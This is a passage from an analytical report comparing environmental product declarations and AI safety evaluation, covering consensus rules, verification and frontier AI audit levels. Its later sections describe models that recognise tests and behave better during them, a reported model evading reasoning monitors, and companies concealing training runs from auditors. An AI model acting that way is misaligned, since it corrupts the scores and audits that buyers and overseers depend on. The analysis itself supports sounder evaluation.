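Panels could also test a draft rule for favouritism by calculating the results under the main alternatives and showing who gains. The Danish researchers did something similar with their window, though only after the operators had published their rules. For AI this takes little extra work, because an evaluator can rescore saved answers. In the scribe example, the panel would publish the ranking with and without omissions before it voted. The makers of A and B would then have to explain in public why a note that leaves out an allergy should pass.

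## How consensus produces weak or loose rules

A panel can be free of capture and still write a weak rule if every member has to accept it. Honest differences of opinion are enough to reduce the rule to the lowest common denominator, which is only what all the members can agree on.

### Five developers and one number

Suppose five developers have to decide how many hours of adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, a chatbot needs before it goes on sale. The most they would accept is 10, 40, 50, 60 and 200 hours respectively. Each votes for any figure up to its own maximum and against anything higher. The highest figure that can pass unanimously is 10 hours, because the first developer rejects anything higher. With a majority vote it is 50, because three developers accept 50 and only two accept 60.

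If a proposal needs k votes, the highest figure that can pass is the k-th largest of the members' maximums. The average, 72 hours here, does not affect this figure. If the most demanding developer raised its maximum from 200 hours to 2,000, neither result would change.

Standards bodies usually work between these two voting rules. ISO defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important group. A panel that overrules one isolated member agrees on 40 hours of testing. But outvoted members of a voluntary scheme can leave, as the wool, leather and fur sectors left the committee on clothing rules. The table assumes that every outvoted developer leaves and that the rest test for exactly the agreed time.

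| Votes needed | Hours agreed | Developers who stay | Total hours of testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 of 5 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 3 | 150 |

Unanimity produces the least testing, but it is the only rule that keeps all five chatbots in the comparison.

The panel would still settle on 10 hours if its members were replaced by people who held the same five opinions but had nothing to gain. A captured panel would write a different rule after that change. The developer's veto is therefore not capture, though it can look like it because blocking a higher figure saves the developer money.

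Adding members to the panel, a common remedy for capture, doesn't help either. When the panel must agree unanimously, a new member can lower the figure but not raise it. A patient group that would accept 1,000 hours doesn't change the figure. If the group also refuses anything under 30 hours, the panel cannot agree on a figure.

Ten hours may be too short to tell a buyer much. Suppose testers find a serious weakness in chatbot P once every 25 hours on average, and in chatbot Q once every 100 hours. If the discoveries come at random, the chance of finding at least one in t hours is

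1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average number of hours per weakness. After 10 hours the testers have a 33 per cent chance of finding something in P and a 10 per cent chance in Q. About 61 per cent of the time they find nothing in either, and the two chatbots look equally safe. After 50 hours that happens only 8 per cent of the time. The 10-hour results are comparable, because both chatbots took the same test, but they rarely show the difference that matters.

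### Dropping a requirement or allowing several methods

A panel that can't agree on how to measure something can easily finish its work by dropping the requirement, which makes the rule weak, or by allowing several methods, which makes the rule loose. A weak rule leaves results comparable but less informative, while a loose rule means they can't be compared.

Suppose a panel on windows disagrees about how to model disposal. These invented figures are in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per square metre.

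| | Factory | Disposal, method 1 | Disposal, method 2 | Total, method 1 | Total, method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window A | 80 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 85 |
| Window B | 85 | 10 | 2 | 95 | 87 |

If the panel drops disposal, the declarations show 80 for A and 85 for B. The buyer learns that A has the cleaner factory but nothing about disposal. If the panel allows both methods, A's maker can declare 85 while B's maker declares 95. These figures look more complete because they include disposal, but they are more misleading. A appears to be 10 kg better, although B is 5 kg better under method 1 and A is only 2 kg better under method 2.

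Rules for environmental declarations contain both kinds of settlement. To meet one of EPA's criteria for category rules, a panel that covers later life cycle stages has to supply a scenario for each. A panel that limits its rules to emissions up to the factory gate can meet the same criterion by stating that it excludes everything else, so a panel deadlocked over disposal can comply by leaving disposal out. European rules for timber instead let sawmills choose among allocation methods, and Germany's IBU likewise allowed a choice of databases.

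If declarations report an optional life cycle stage on its own line, a buyer can ignore it and compare the rest. But without the manufacturer's data, nobody can undo a choice of allocation method that is already included in the factory figure.

Sometimes a panel can avoid both outcomes by requiring results from every method. EPA suggests this for green electricity. In its example, a product causes 100 kg of emissions, 20 kg of them from electricity, and the factory buys certificates for half of its electricity. The result is 100 kg without the certificates and 90 kg with them. One of EPA's optional criteria would have the declaration report both figures, so a buyer could compare products either way.

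If a panel can't agree on which of two scorers to use for an AI evaluation, it could ask for results from both, because running a second scorer on a model's saved answers adds little expense. But a second round of human testing could cost as much as the first, and the developers with the lowest spending limits would refuse it.

### Choosing the most favourable rules

Forum shopping means choosing whichever competing rule set gives the best result. In environmental declarations, the forum is usually the programme operator. Even if two operators each have one strict method, the system can still be loose because the manufacturer picks the operator.

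Consider two windows under the rules of two invented operators, X and Y.

| | Operator X | Operator Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window A | 80 kg | 60 kg |
| Window B | 90 kg | 68 kg |

Window A is better under both sets of rules. If both makers choose the rules that most favour their own product, they both choose Y, and A still has the better score, 60 to B's 68. In general, a product that beats another under every rule set also beats it when each maker uses its own most favourable set. The ranking can be wrong when only some makers choose their rules this way. If B's maker has a consultant who knows about Y, and A's maker simply publishes with X, the buyer sees 68 for B and 80 for A and picks the worse window.

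Shopping for rules also weakens any fixed limit. If a public buyer accepts only windows declared at under 70 kg, both windows qualify under Y's rules but neither does under X's.

Operators have a reason to let this continue, since they earn fees from the manufacturers that publish with them. If X and Y both wanted to adopt a stricter method, whichever moved first would risk losing customers to the other. This pressure can block a stricter method much as the veto did in the panel of five, but without the operators having to meet. The Danish window experiment showed that manufacturers could benefit from shopping among operators, but not that they choose operators for this reason. Many may prefer one that works in their language or that their customers know.

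An AI developer can choose favorable rules more easily than a manufacturer can, because it doesn't need a program operator's approval. It can run several benchmarks privately and publish the one that makes its model look best.

### EPA's attempt to raise the floor

A large buyer can discourage weak and loose rules by refusing to accept results produced under them. The US government tried this with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave EPA $250 million to improve environmental declarations. The act also provided $100 million for labelling construction materials with much lower emissions than similar products.

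A label needs a limit, and a limit is fair only if manufacturers calculate their results in the same way. EPA (2024) judged that the ISO standards did not ensure this. It planned to improve the data first, then set limits for each type of product, and finally award the labels. Its criteria for category rules were part of the first stage. They were not legally binding on operators, so an industry that disliked them could choose not to take part in the label program.

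The criteria came in three tiers. A baseline of 35 applied at once, eight more were due to join the baseline in January 2026, and 17 "leadership" criteria were optional. EPA said it might later move some of the leadership criteria into the baseline.

| Subject | Baseline, August 2024 | Added in January 2026 | Leadership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data from suppliers | Specific data where possible | Data from the actual plant for any input that causes at least 75% of factory-gate emissions | The same for inputs that cause at least 50% |
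| Public databases | A free public dataset for electricity, fuels and transport | The datasets EPA has chosen | |
| Missing data on scenarios | | A cautious default value | |
| Data quality | A stated scope and quality for background data | A full assessment by any named method | A full assessment by EPA's method |

The January 2026 additions addressed faults that had undermined comparisons. One fault was that a concrete supplier could switch to a cleaner cement plant and see no change in its declaration. Under the additions, if the study behind the rules found that cement caused 80 per cent of concrete's emissions, the supplier would have to use the figure for the cement plant it buys from, wherever one existed. At 70 per cent, only the leadership tier would require this. Neither requirement would apply to a product with two main inputs that each caused 45 per cent of its emissions.

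EPA also wanted panels to use the "worst yet realistic value" as the default where a manufacturer had no data. A cautious default gives manufacturers a reason to collect evidence, unlike the German default of 50 years for windows.

EPA wrote the criteria itself, with help from other federal agencies, so no industry member had a veto. But the label depended on industries choosing to join, and commenters on the draft put similar pressure on EPA. In a summary of its revisions, EPA reports that nearly 50 organisations and individuals commented, and that many worried about the cost of updating existing rules.

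EPA responded to that worry mainly by dividing the criteria into tiers and delaying some of them until 2026, which made the rule weaker for a time but not looser. Other changes gave panels more freedom. EPA let each panel set its own cut-off rules and accepted that rules for related products might not agree, asking panels only to identify and explain the differences. Each panel's cut-off rules still apply to every product in its category, so the inconsistency arises between categories, for instance when an engineer adds the figures for steel to those for concrete.

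Comments led EPA to weaken some requirements, but it still required a life cycle assessment to support each set of category rules, because other agencies wanted declarations that would stand up in a legal dispute over procurement. It did let panels use an existing assessment, though, if it was public and recent.

By December 2024, EPA had found two sets of rules to conform. The asphalt association's rules met the first baseline. Smart EPD's rules for cement substitutes had the status "Baseline Effective 1/1/26", which is the name of the second tier, so they appear to have met its stricter requirements a year early.

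Two is a small number, and only one of the four materials EPA had put first (concrete, asphalt, steel and glass) was on the list. But the criteria were four months old, and panels had written most existing rules before the criteria came out. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether the floor was too high. The cement substitutes are better evidence, because they show that at least one panel could meet the later tier.

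### How the programme lost its buyer and its money

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the federal "Buy Clean" policy, according to Gallucci's *Trump rescinds federal program to boost low-carbon building materials*. The order had told agencies to favour materials with lower emissions, which gave manufacturers a reason to want the label.

EPA selected 38 businesses, universities and non-profit organisations to share nearly 160 million dollars for better declarations and category rules. It later cancelled 116 million dollars of these grants to 21 recipients, including trade groups, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Decimates Grant Program Aimed at Measuring and Reducing Construction Material Emissions*. McLaren (2025) notes in *EPA Terminates $116 Million in Grants for Reducing Emissions from Construction Materials* that the grants were also meant to help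 American manufacturers sell in countries with stricter emissions rules.

One recipient, the Building Materials Re-Use Association, which had won $6.7 million, sued EPA in July 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case, *Building Materials Re-Use Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, as ongoing in January 2026.

Congress took back the uncommitted money in the budget law of July 2025. The Environmental Protection Network, which tracks EPA's funding, puts this at 70 million of the 100 million dollars for labels and 226 million of the 250 million for declarations, or about 85 per cent of the original funding.

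The label may still exist in law. In the Congressional Record (2025), Senator Shelley Moore Capito explains that one section of the same law both repealed a climate fund and withdrew its money, whereas the Environmental Protection Network lists only a withdrawal of money for the label. But the programme had got no further than drafts of an approach to setting emissions limits and a template for deciding which products were eligible, which EPA put out for comment in late 2024.

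### A private successor with a lower floor

Eastern Research Group (ERG), a consultancy that had worked for EPA on construction emissions, took up part of the programme. In July 2025 it announced a scheme for identifying good declarations, and in March 2026 it published its requirements. ERG planned to add the first approved declarations to its database in the second half of 2026.

ERG (2026) evaluates all 35 of EPA's original baseline criteria. It leaves out the 17 leadership criteria on the grounds that EPA never required them. It also leaves out the eight additions due in January 2026, acknowledging that the date has passed but saying that the federal programmes that would have helped panels comply have been "paused".

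That reason is convincing for some of the additions. A panel can't require datasets chosen by EPA if the agency no longer maintains them, and small suppliers may not have plant data without grants to pay for it. The reason is less convincing for the cautious default values, because a panel can choose those from its own assessment and its members' knowledge of the industry, and so could still meet that criterion without federal money.

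ERG's minimum requirements ended up lower even though no panel bargained them down. The stricter tier depended on a shared resource that only the government provided, and ERG dropped the tier when that resource was no longer available. Similarly, if an AI protocol relied on a government institute's secret prompts or judge model and the institute closed, the panel would have to find a replacement or leave out that part of the test.

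Some of ERG's interpretations also loosen the original criteria. Under EPA's baseline, panels must prescribe one free public dataset each for electricity, fuels and transport. Under a neighbouring criterion, panels that prescribe no datasets must make manufacturers disclose the ones they used. ERG reconciles the two by accepting disclosure for both. Two manufacturers could then pass with different databases, though readers would know which ones.

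ERG's treatment of green electricity leaves a similar gap. Category rules pass if they either ban certificates or allow them and explain how to count them. If two operators chose differently for the same product, both sets of rules could qualify, and the factory in EPA's example could declare 100 kg under one and 90 kg under the other.

ERG is stricter on other points. Rules fail if they tell manufacturers to follow ISO's allocation method without spelling it out. They also fail if they say that declarations are never comparable, because EPA wanted comparison to be possible under stated conditions. A panel can therefore no longer use such a statement to avoid settling a disagreement.

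ERG offers operators a second way to qualify, through the PCR Open Standard, which the American Center for Life Cycle Assessment (ACLCA), a professional body, published in 2022. The standard consists of three checklists, for the operator, the committee that writes the rules and the panel that reviews them. It has three levels of conformance (Transparency, Procurement and Data source), and ERG asks for Transparency. For this route, ERG relies on checklists that the operator has filled in, whereas under the EPA route it assesses the category rules itself.

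For construction products, an operator can choose between the two routes. An operator whose rules would fail EPA's baseline could try the ACLCA checklists instead, which would be forum shopping by operators. The routes overlap a good deal, because EPA based many of its criteria on ACLCA's. But EPA wrote its own criteria partly because it thought the ACLCA guidance did not cover certain aspects of data quality and transparency. ERG's scheme needs the ACLCA route for products outside construction, because EPA's criteria were never intended for them. Requiring the EPA route wherever it applies would remove the choice.

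### AILuminate as a weak rule

AILuminate is weak in some respects but not loose, because it tests every system with the same prompts and scorer. The effects of the working group's consensus process are visible mainly in what the benchmark leaves out.

AILuminate tests only single exchanges, so it cannot detect a chatbot that refuses at first and gives in after several messages. Suppose chatbots P and Q both give harmful answers to 2 per cent of first requests. After some persistence, P gives harmful answers to another 2 per cent and Q to another 20 per cent. AILuminate would give them about the same grade. The grades would be accurate for first requests, but a clinic whose patients talk to the chatbot for an hour could not use them to choose between P and Q.

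Ghosh and colleagues also describe a "common-denominator approach to locale", meaning that one set of definitions has to serve many countries. Helping an adult buy cannabis is lawful in Canada, but in Japan it helps someone break the law. A benchmark ignores such cases if it counts only answers that people in every country would call harmful. If country 1 recognises eight kinds of violation, country 2 recognises six, and they share five, a common test covers only those five. A buyer in country 1 gets no information on the other three.

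A loose rule would instead let each developer use its home country's definitions. The test would then cover more harms, but nobody could compare a Canadian chatbot's failure rate with a Japanese one's. MLCommons's planned regional versions could avoid both problems if developers run a region's test on every system sold there. A shared core plus a separately reported regional part would work like the modules in a construction declaration. A buyer could compare any two chatbots on the core and would need only the regional result for the place where patients will use them.

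### Whether weak rules get stronger

People who defend a weak shared rule argue that a panel can add requirements later, once companies have agreed to take the same test and have staff, software and published results. EPA's tiers were an unusually explicit version of this plan, because EPA told operators in 2024 what would change in 2026. Smart EPD's early compliance suggests that such advance notice can work.

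The example of the five developers shows a gap in the argument. If the panel meets again next year under the same voting rule, the developer that refused 11 hours will refuse them again unless something raises its limit. Technology could do that. If automated testing cut the cost of an hour by four fifths, a developer that could afford 10 hours could afford 50, and the panel could unanimously adopt 50 without anybody changing their mind. The same software would also help attackers, so some of the extra hours would be needed just to keep pace with them.

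Demand from buyers could also raise the limit, and EPA was relying on it. When the federal government withdrew, the stricter tier lost its force before the date arrived. Some demand remained. Gallucci reports that 13 states said they would keep working together to buy lower-carbon materials, and that the American steel industry's trade association expected carmakers and architects to continue asking for emissions data. ERG's scheme depends on buyers like these.

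Even with ERG's omissions, the minimum requirements are stricter than they were. Advice from 2013 on writing category rules informed ACLCA's 2022 checklists, which in turn informed EPA's 2024 criteria. ERG now enforces the first baseline more precisely than EPA's text stated it. But this progress took 13 years and came mostly from outside the panels that write the rules. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a protocol that tightened this slowly would lag far behind the products it covers.

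A loose rule is probably harder to tighten than a weak one. Adding a requirement to a weak rule burdens every member, while choosing one method from a loose rule hurts only the members who had chosen another. Their published results get worse although their products have not changed. In the window experiment, a maker that had to replace the 50-year default with 25 years would see its climate result rise by about three quarters, from 57 to 100 on a scale where the 25-year result is 100. That maker would have a strong reason to object, and under consensus its objection alone may stop the change.

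EPA saw a different solution to loose rules. It believed that methods could be made consistent across industries only through a voluntary consensus standard involving those industries, governments and assessors, and it offered its criteria as a starting point. A larger group would include the people whose methods conflict, which no single panel can do. It would also include more members who will accept only weak requirements, so the resulting standard is likely to be consistent but undemanding.

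If a panel on AI systems has to choose, weak rules are therefore a better starting point than loose ones, provided that the protocol lists what it leaves out. The panel for medical scribes might at first agree to measure only false statements, and postpone omissions until doctors settle which ones matter. The published result should then be called a rate of false statements, not a safety score, so that hospitals do not mistake a lack of data on omissions for a good result. The panel could also write the date for adding omissions into the first version, and hospitals could put the same date in their purchasing contracts, so that the requirement no longer depends on one agency's budget.

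## What third-party verification can establish

A hospital that compares AI scribes by their published error rates has to trust that each maker followed the protocol and reported its results honestly. Buyers who compare windows by their EPDs have the same problem, so EPD programmes require a verifier to check each declaration or the process that produces it.

A verifier could check a window's declaration for conformity, accuracy and validity. The declaration conforms if the manufacturer followed the category rules, for example by including disposal. It is accurate if the inputs are true, for example if the factory burned as much gas as the assessor entered. It is valid if the result measures what buyers take it to measure. A manufacturer that misreads its gas meter can follow every rule and still publish a wrong figure. If a rule assumes 50 years of service for a window that lasts 25, a declaration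 can follow that rule, use accurate factory records and still mislead buyers.

### What an EPD verifier checks

Verifiers mainly check that a declaration follows the rules. Under EPD International's *General Programme Instructions for the International EPD System* (2025), a verifier compares the declaration with the category rules and checks that the assessor multiplied the emissions by the right characterisation factors. Anyone may request the verification report, but the full assessment behind the declaration stays confidential.

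Verifiers check accuracy partly by sampling. EPD International recommends comparing the most influential processes, and a random selection of the others, with their original data sources. Suppose an assessment has 60 processes, and the verifier checks the ten that dominate the climate result and a random ten of the remaining 50. Each of those 50 then has a one in five chance of being checked. An error in one of them would hardly change the climate total, but a process that causes 1 per cent of a product's climate impact might cause 40 per cent of its ozone depletion.

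That may help explain a pattern that Johnsen and Tellnes (2022) report in *Verification of Environmental Product Declarations (EPDs)*. Informal reviews in Norway suggested that many declarations contain at least minor errors, particularly in the less prominent impact categories. They also note that the report may not match the software that calculates the result. For example, an assessor can write 10 kg in the report but enter 100 kg in the software. Finding such a mistake means checking every number and formula, and they doubt that verifiers give this tedious job full priority.

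The German operator IBU describes its verification as a check of documents for plausibility, completeness and consistency. IBU's *FAQ* states that verification involves no on-site inspection, whereas EPD International lets the verifier decide whether to visit. A plausibility check catches a factory that reports a tenth of the gas its competitors use, but it would probably miss one that under-reports its use by 5 per cent, because actual gas use varies between factories by more than that.

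Outside records allow a firmer check. For factories that claim green electricity, EPA suggested that verifiers ask for a report showing that the certificates have been retired, meaning that nobody can sell them again. The verifier would then confirm that the report names the same company as the declaration, and that the certificates cover the same 12 months as the electricity. The criteria for category rules did not include these suggestions.

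The panel that reviews the category rules is mostly responsible for validity. The 2006 edition of ISO 14025 requires a declaration to consider all relevant environmental aspects, including those that a life cycle assessment does not cover. Johnsen and Tellnes write that in practice declarations rarely if ever include aspects outside the assessment, and that verifiers work through largely technical checklists. They propose adding an "environmental completeness check" to the verifiers' tasks. This would be demanding for verifiers, who, they concede, can't settle which environmental issues matter most.

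### Who does the checking, and who pays

In the International EPD System, manufacturers find and hire their own verifiers. Crowter Elfving, in *What is the role of a verifier?*, advises them to get quotes from two or three and explains that the operator's secretariat takes no part in the transaction. IBU instead assigns a verifier and charges the manufacturer a fixed fee. According to IBU's *Creation of EPDs*, the fee was 2,700 euros in January 2026, up from 2,000 euros in an entry from 2024. At an assumed rate of 100 euros an hour, the 2026 fee would cover 27 hours of work.

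Because IBU assigns verifiers, a manufacturer can't take its next declaration to a more lenient one. Assignment protects buyers less well against interests that manufacturers share, because IBU is an association of about 330 companies and trade bodies from the building materials industry. EPD International relies on rules of conduct. Verifiers may not verify a declaration they advised on, must report pressure from clients, and must guard against becoming too familiar with repeat clients. The secretariat also reserves the right to assign verifiers. These rules depend heavily on verifiers reporting the clients who pay them, so IBU's arrangement looks safer, but a proper test would compare error rates under the two systems.

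Large manufacturers can often avoid an outside check of each declaration. EPD International's *Verification* describes three routes to publication.

| Route | What the outsider examines | Who checks each declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party verification | The assessment and the declaration | The outside verifier |
| Process certification | The company's procedure, at regular audits | An employee of the company |
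| Pre-verified tool | The software | The outside verifier, with a reduced check for each declaration or an annual procedure |

EPD-Norge's *General Programme Instructions* (2019) also let companies approve their own declarations. EPD Hub's *Independent internal verification* describes an exam and a trial verification for manufacturers' own staff. The status of those who pass doesn't expire, but they have to keep up with rule changes.

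Software has made responsibility less clear. When Johnsen and Tellnes wrote, a Norwegian verifier approved a tool on the basis of one example declaration and a background report. The verifier's job ended there, but the tool went on producing declarations. If one was wrong, it was unclear whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the operator should have caught the error. NSF settles liability by having each declaration state that its owner alone is responsible for the content, but that doesn't make anyone more likely to find the mistake.

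### What qualifications verifiers need

To verify alone for EPD International, an applicant needs five years of experience in life cycle assessment and must have carried out at least five assessments and five independent reviews in the previous five years. New verifiers are on probation for their first declaration, and all verifiers must do some relevant work every year to stay on the list. The operator relies on verifiers to declare that they know enough about the product for each job.

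EPA's recommendations were looser. Besides knowledge of the sector, a verifier needed only one of three credentials: work for an accredited organisation, a professional certificate or five years of relevant experience. Verifiers relying on a certificate or experience also needed two letters of reference. The verifier would sign a statement denying any financial or political stake in the result. ECO Platform's *Verification Guidelines* accept coaching by a more experienced colleague if a verifier lacks experience.

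Stricter requirements would reduce the already small supply of verifiers. EPD International's *Individual verifier application* mentions more than 150 individual verifiers and tens of thousands of declarations since 1998. IBU says that verification ideally takes about eight weeks, but in 2024 it told manufacturers to expect about six months because demand was high and verifiers were scarce.

Johnsen and Tellnes suggest concentrating verification effort where it matters most. Under the CE system, which governs the marking of construction products sold in Europe, an outside body inspects factories that make important materials such as concrete and glued laminated timber. Makers of mouldings face lighter checks. Verification of declarations could work the same way, with a site visit for cement and a document check for skirting boards.

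### Faults that verifiers missed

In the review by Gelowitz and McArthur, 19 of 50 verified declarations lacked information that ISO required, and four contained contradictions. These are mostly failures of conformity, which should be the easiest to catch, because anyone can find a missing item by comparing the published document with the standard. The review can't show how many declarations were inaccurate, because readers can't detect an error such as a wrong gas reading from the published document. The share with some kind of fault may therefore have been higher.

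Some of the faults may have been trivial, though. NSF's 2026 core rules, which three outside experts reviewed, expire on 31 January 2031 according to the cover and on 28 February according to the pages inside, but this discrepancy would be unlikely to mislead a buyer about concrete. The verifiers were not necessarily careless either. If a set of category rules left out an ISO requirement, a verifier who worked from those rules could easily overlook it.

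The 2017 review does not give today's error rate, but it is good evidence that verification did not guarantee a complete document. A hospital should expect no more from a verified AI result unless the verifier does a stronger check than reading the maker's report.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger form of checking for companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the most capable. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

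The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can support | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Remote use of the system with safety filters on or off, some documents, a few interviews | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, wider interviews | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
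| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications, over several years | The company has hidden no large training run | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | The company kept to an agreement even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

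When the paper came out, only AAL-1 was ready to use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, as an IBU verifier does with a manufacturer's records. But the auditor also runs tests, which EPD verifiers don't do. An evaluator can give a chatbot the same prompts again, whereas nobody can repeat a factory's year of production to check its gas consumption. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests.

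Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot failed on 2 per cent of 10,000 prompts. An auditor who reruns 1,000 of them should expect about 20 failures, though chance could put the number anywhere from about 11 to 29. If the auditor finds 40, the report is probably wrong. The developer may have run the test many times and published the best run, or tested a different version. This check would give AI results better evidence of accuracy than most EPDs have.

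To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want payment that doesn't depend on the findings, but they note that an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. Other industries often treat a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. That limit is hard to meet with so few frontier developers, since an auditor with five equal clients gets 20 per cent of its income from each. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

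Most makers of ordinary products could not afford these audits. The paper's rough estimate is 300,000 to 600,000 dollars for AAL-1, a million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the top levels. Even the lowest figure is about a hundred times IBU's verification fee. A scribe maker needs a narrower service, in which an outsider reruns the category protocol on the version that hospitals will receive and confirms the score.

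### Products that change before the check is finished

EPD verification assumes that a product stays much the same for the five years that a declaration normally runs. NSF's core rules set the same term. The manufacturer must check for significant changes at least once a year, but needs a verifier only if it finds something that requires an update.

If a company updated its scribe every three weeks and verification took IBU's ideal eight weeks, two newer versions would be on sale by the time the result appeared. After a six-month wait, there would be eight. Rules can also become outdated. A chatbot protocol written in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would have remained in force until early 2026 if it had a five-year term.

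Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that name the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse or drop to a lower level when a condition changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as management once or twice a year, review each major release as it happened, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 10 per cent rise that triggers an EPD update, and they list this among the unsolved problems.

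Process certification is a partial answer. An outsider could approve a scribe maker's retesting procedure, and the maker would then run the protocol itself on every new version. The outsider would make surprise checks on the live product, and could use statistical signatures, one of the AAL-2 methods, to confirm that customers were getting the model the company had tested. But the maker would need to have the prompts to run the tests itself, which is a problem.

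### Training to the test

A developer who has the test prompts can train a system to handle them. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in answer to 6 per cent of questions about medicines. Its developer trains it on the protocol's 1,000 questions until it fails on only 1 per cent of them, while the rate on other questions stays at 6 per cent. A verifier who reruns the test gets 1 per cent and confirms the report. The result meets the requirements for conformity and accuracy, but it is not valid because it no longer shows how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice on other questions about medicines. EPD verifiers mostly leave the assessment of validity to the panel.

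A panel can't permanently ensure a test's validity when it writes the rules, because a test that is valid when published can stop being valid as developers train on it. They may do so unintentionally, since published prompts can end up in the internet text that models learn from. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which names inflated test results as one reason evaluations fail to predict how systems perform in real use.

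AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret for this reason. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose running tests in secure environments where the company can't see or influence them, as regulators already do for food, medical devices and car emissions. One such system, built by OpenMined, lets the evaluator and the developer each keep their material private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

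Keeping test prompts secret makes buyers more dependent on the verifier, because they can't repeat the test themselves. EPA wanted federal agencies to be able to repeat the calculations behind a declaration, and objected to category rules that would have forced agencies to buy access to private databases. A verifier could reduce this dependence by writing new prompts for each round and publishing the old ones afterwards. If a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of the old prompts and 6 per cent of the new ones, training on the old set is a likely cause. The new prompts might simply be harder, so the verifier would need to test every product in the category on them. If the failure rate on new prompts has fallen too, the training has made the chatbot safer.

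### Models that recognise a test

New questions don't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Unlike a window, a car can be built to do this. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model may learn the typical features of a test without anyone intending it.

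Developers have reported such signs in their system cards. OpenAI found that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so an evaluator can't rely on those monitors to reveal every case. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would with a customer, so signs of recognition alone don't show how much a score is off.

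If chatbots behave differently when they recognise a test, even a shared protocol can rank them wrongly. For example, if chatbot P recognises 80 per cent of test conversations and behaves better in them, while chatbot Q always behaves the same way, P could score higher than Q but behave worse in ordinary use.

| | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate when it recognises a test | 1% | 3% |
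| Failure rate otherwise | 5% | 3% |
| Score in the test | 1.8% | 3% |
| Failure rate with patients | 5% | 3% |

P's score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent, so the hospital would choose P, the more dangerous product. The verifier would find nothing wrong with either report.

Auditors at AAL-2 would look for this kind of behaviour with access to the model's internals, which a hospital's supplier may not have. A simpler precaution is to make the test look like ordinary use. This is fairly easy for a scribe, because it normally receives recorded consultations. It is harder for a therapy chatbot, because an evaluator testing many emergencies has to invent most of them. Hospitals could also have clinicians check a sample of real notes after purchase and compare the error rate with the test score.

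### Who may evaluate AI systems in the United States

The *five-step roadmap* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, which the AI news publication Transformer described on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These proposals, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they do not settle a dispute over who should do the testing.

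One option is to license evaluators, so that only those with official approval could do the tests the law requires. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for accreditation under a supervisory body, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw approval from bad ones. Buyers can't easily judge an evaluator's competence, and without a common standard a developer can choose a lenient evaluator. But few people have the necessary skills and the methods are still changing, so strict licensing could produce queues like IBU's or keep evaluators using tests that developers have already learned to pass.

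The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch decisions as they happened and would not depend on the company for income. They could also use classified information, which Brundage and colleagues think the highest assurance level may require. But they argue against relying on government alone, because it may lack the expertise, staff and speed. Officials can also come under political pressure. According to Transformer, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

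A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have required neither. Evaluators would have needed no licence under the version Politico published in October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). University groups and small specialist firms could then begin at once, and more evaluators might run a greater variety of tests. But without other safeguards, the developers being tested, including Anthropic, could choose whichever evaluators suited them. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

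These proposals target the most advanced models and the most serious dangers. An evaluator licensed to test whether a model can attack a power grid may know nothing about drug allergies in clinical notes, so hospitals would still need someone to verify their scribes' results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. The operator of a scribe protocol could also copy IBU without waiting for Congress, by charging every maker the same fee and assigning evaluators itself.
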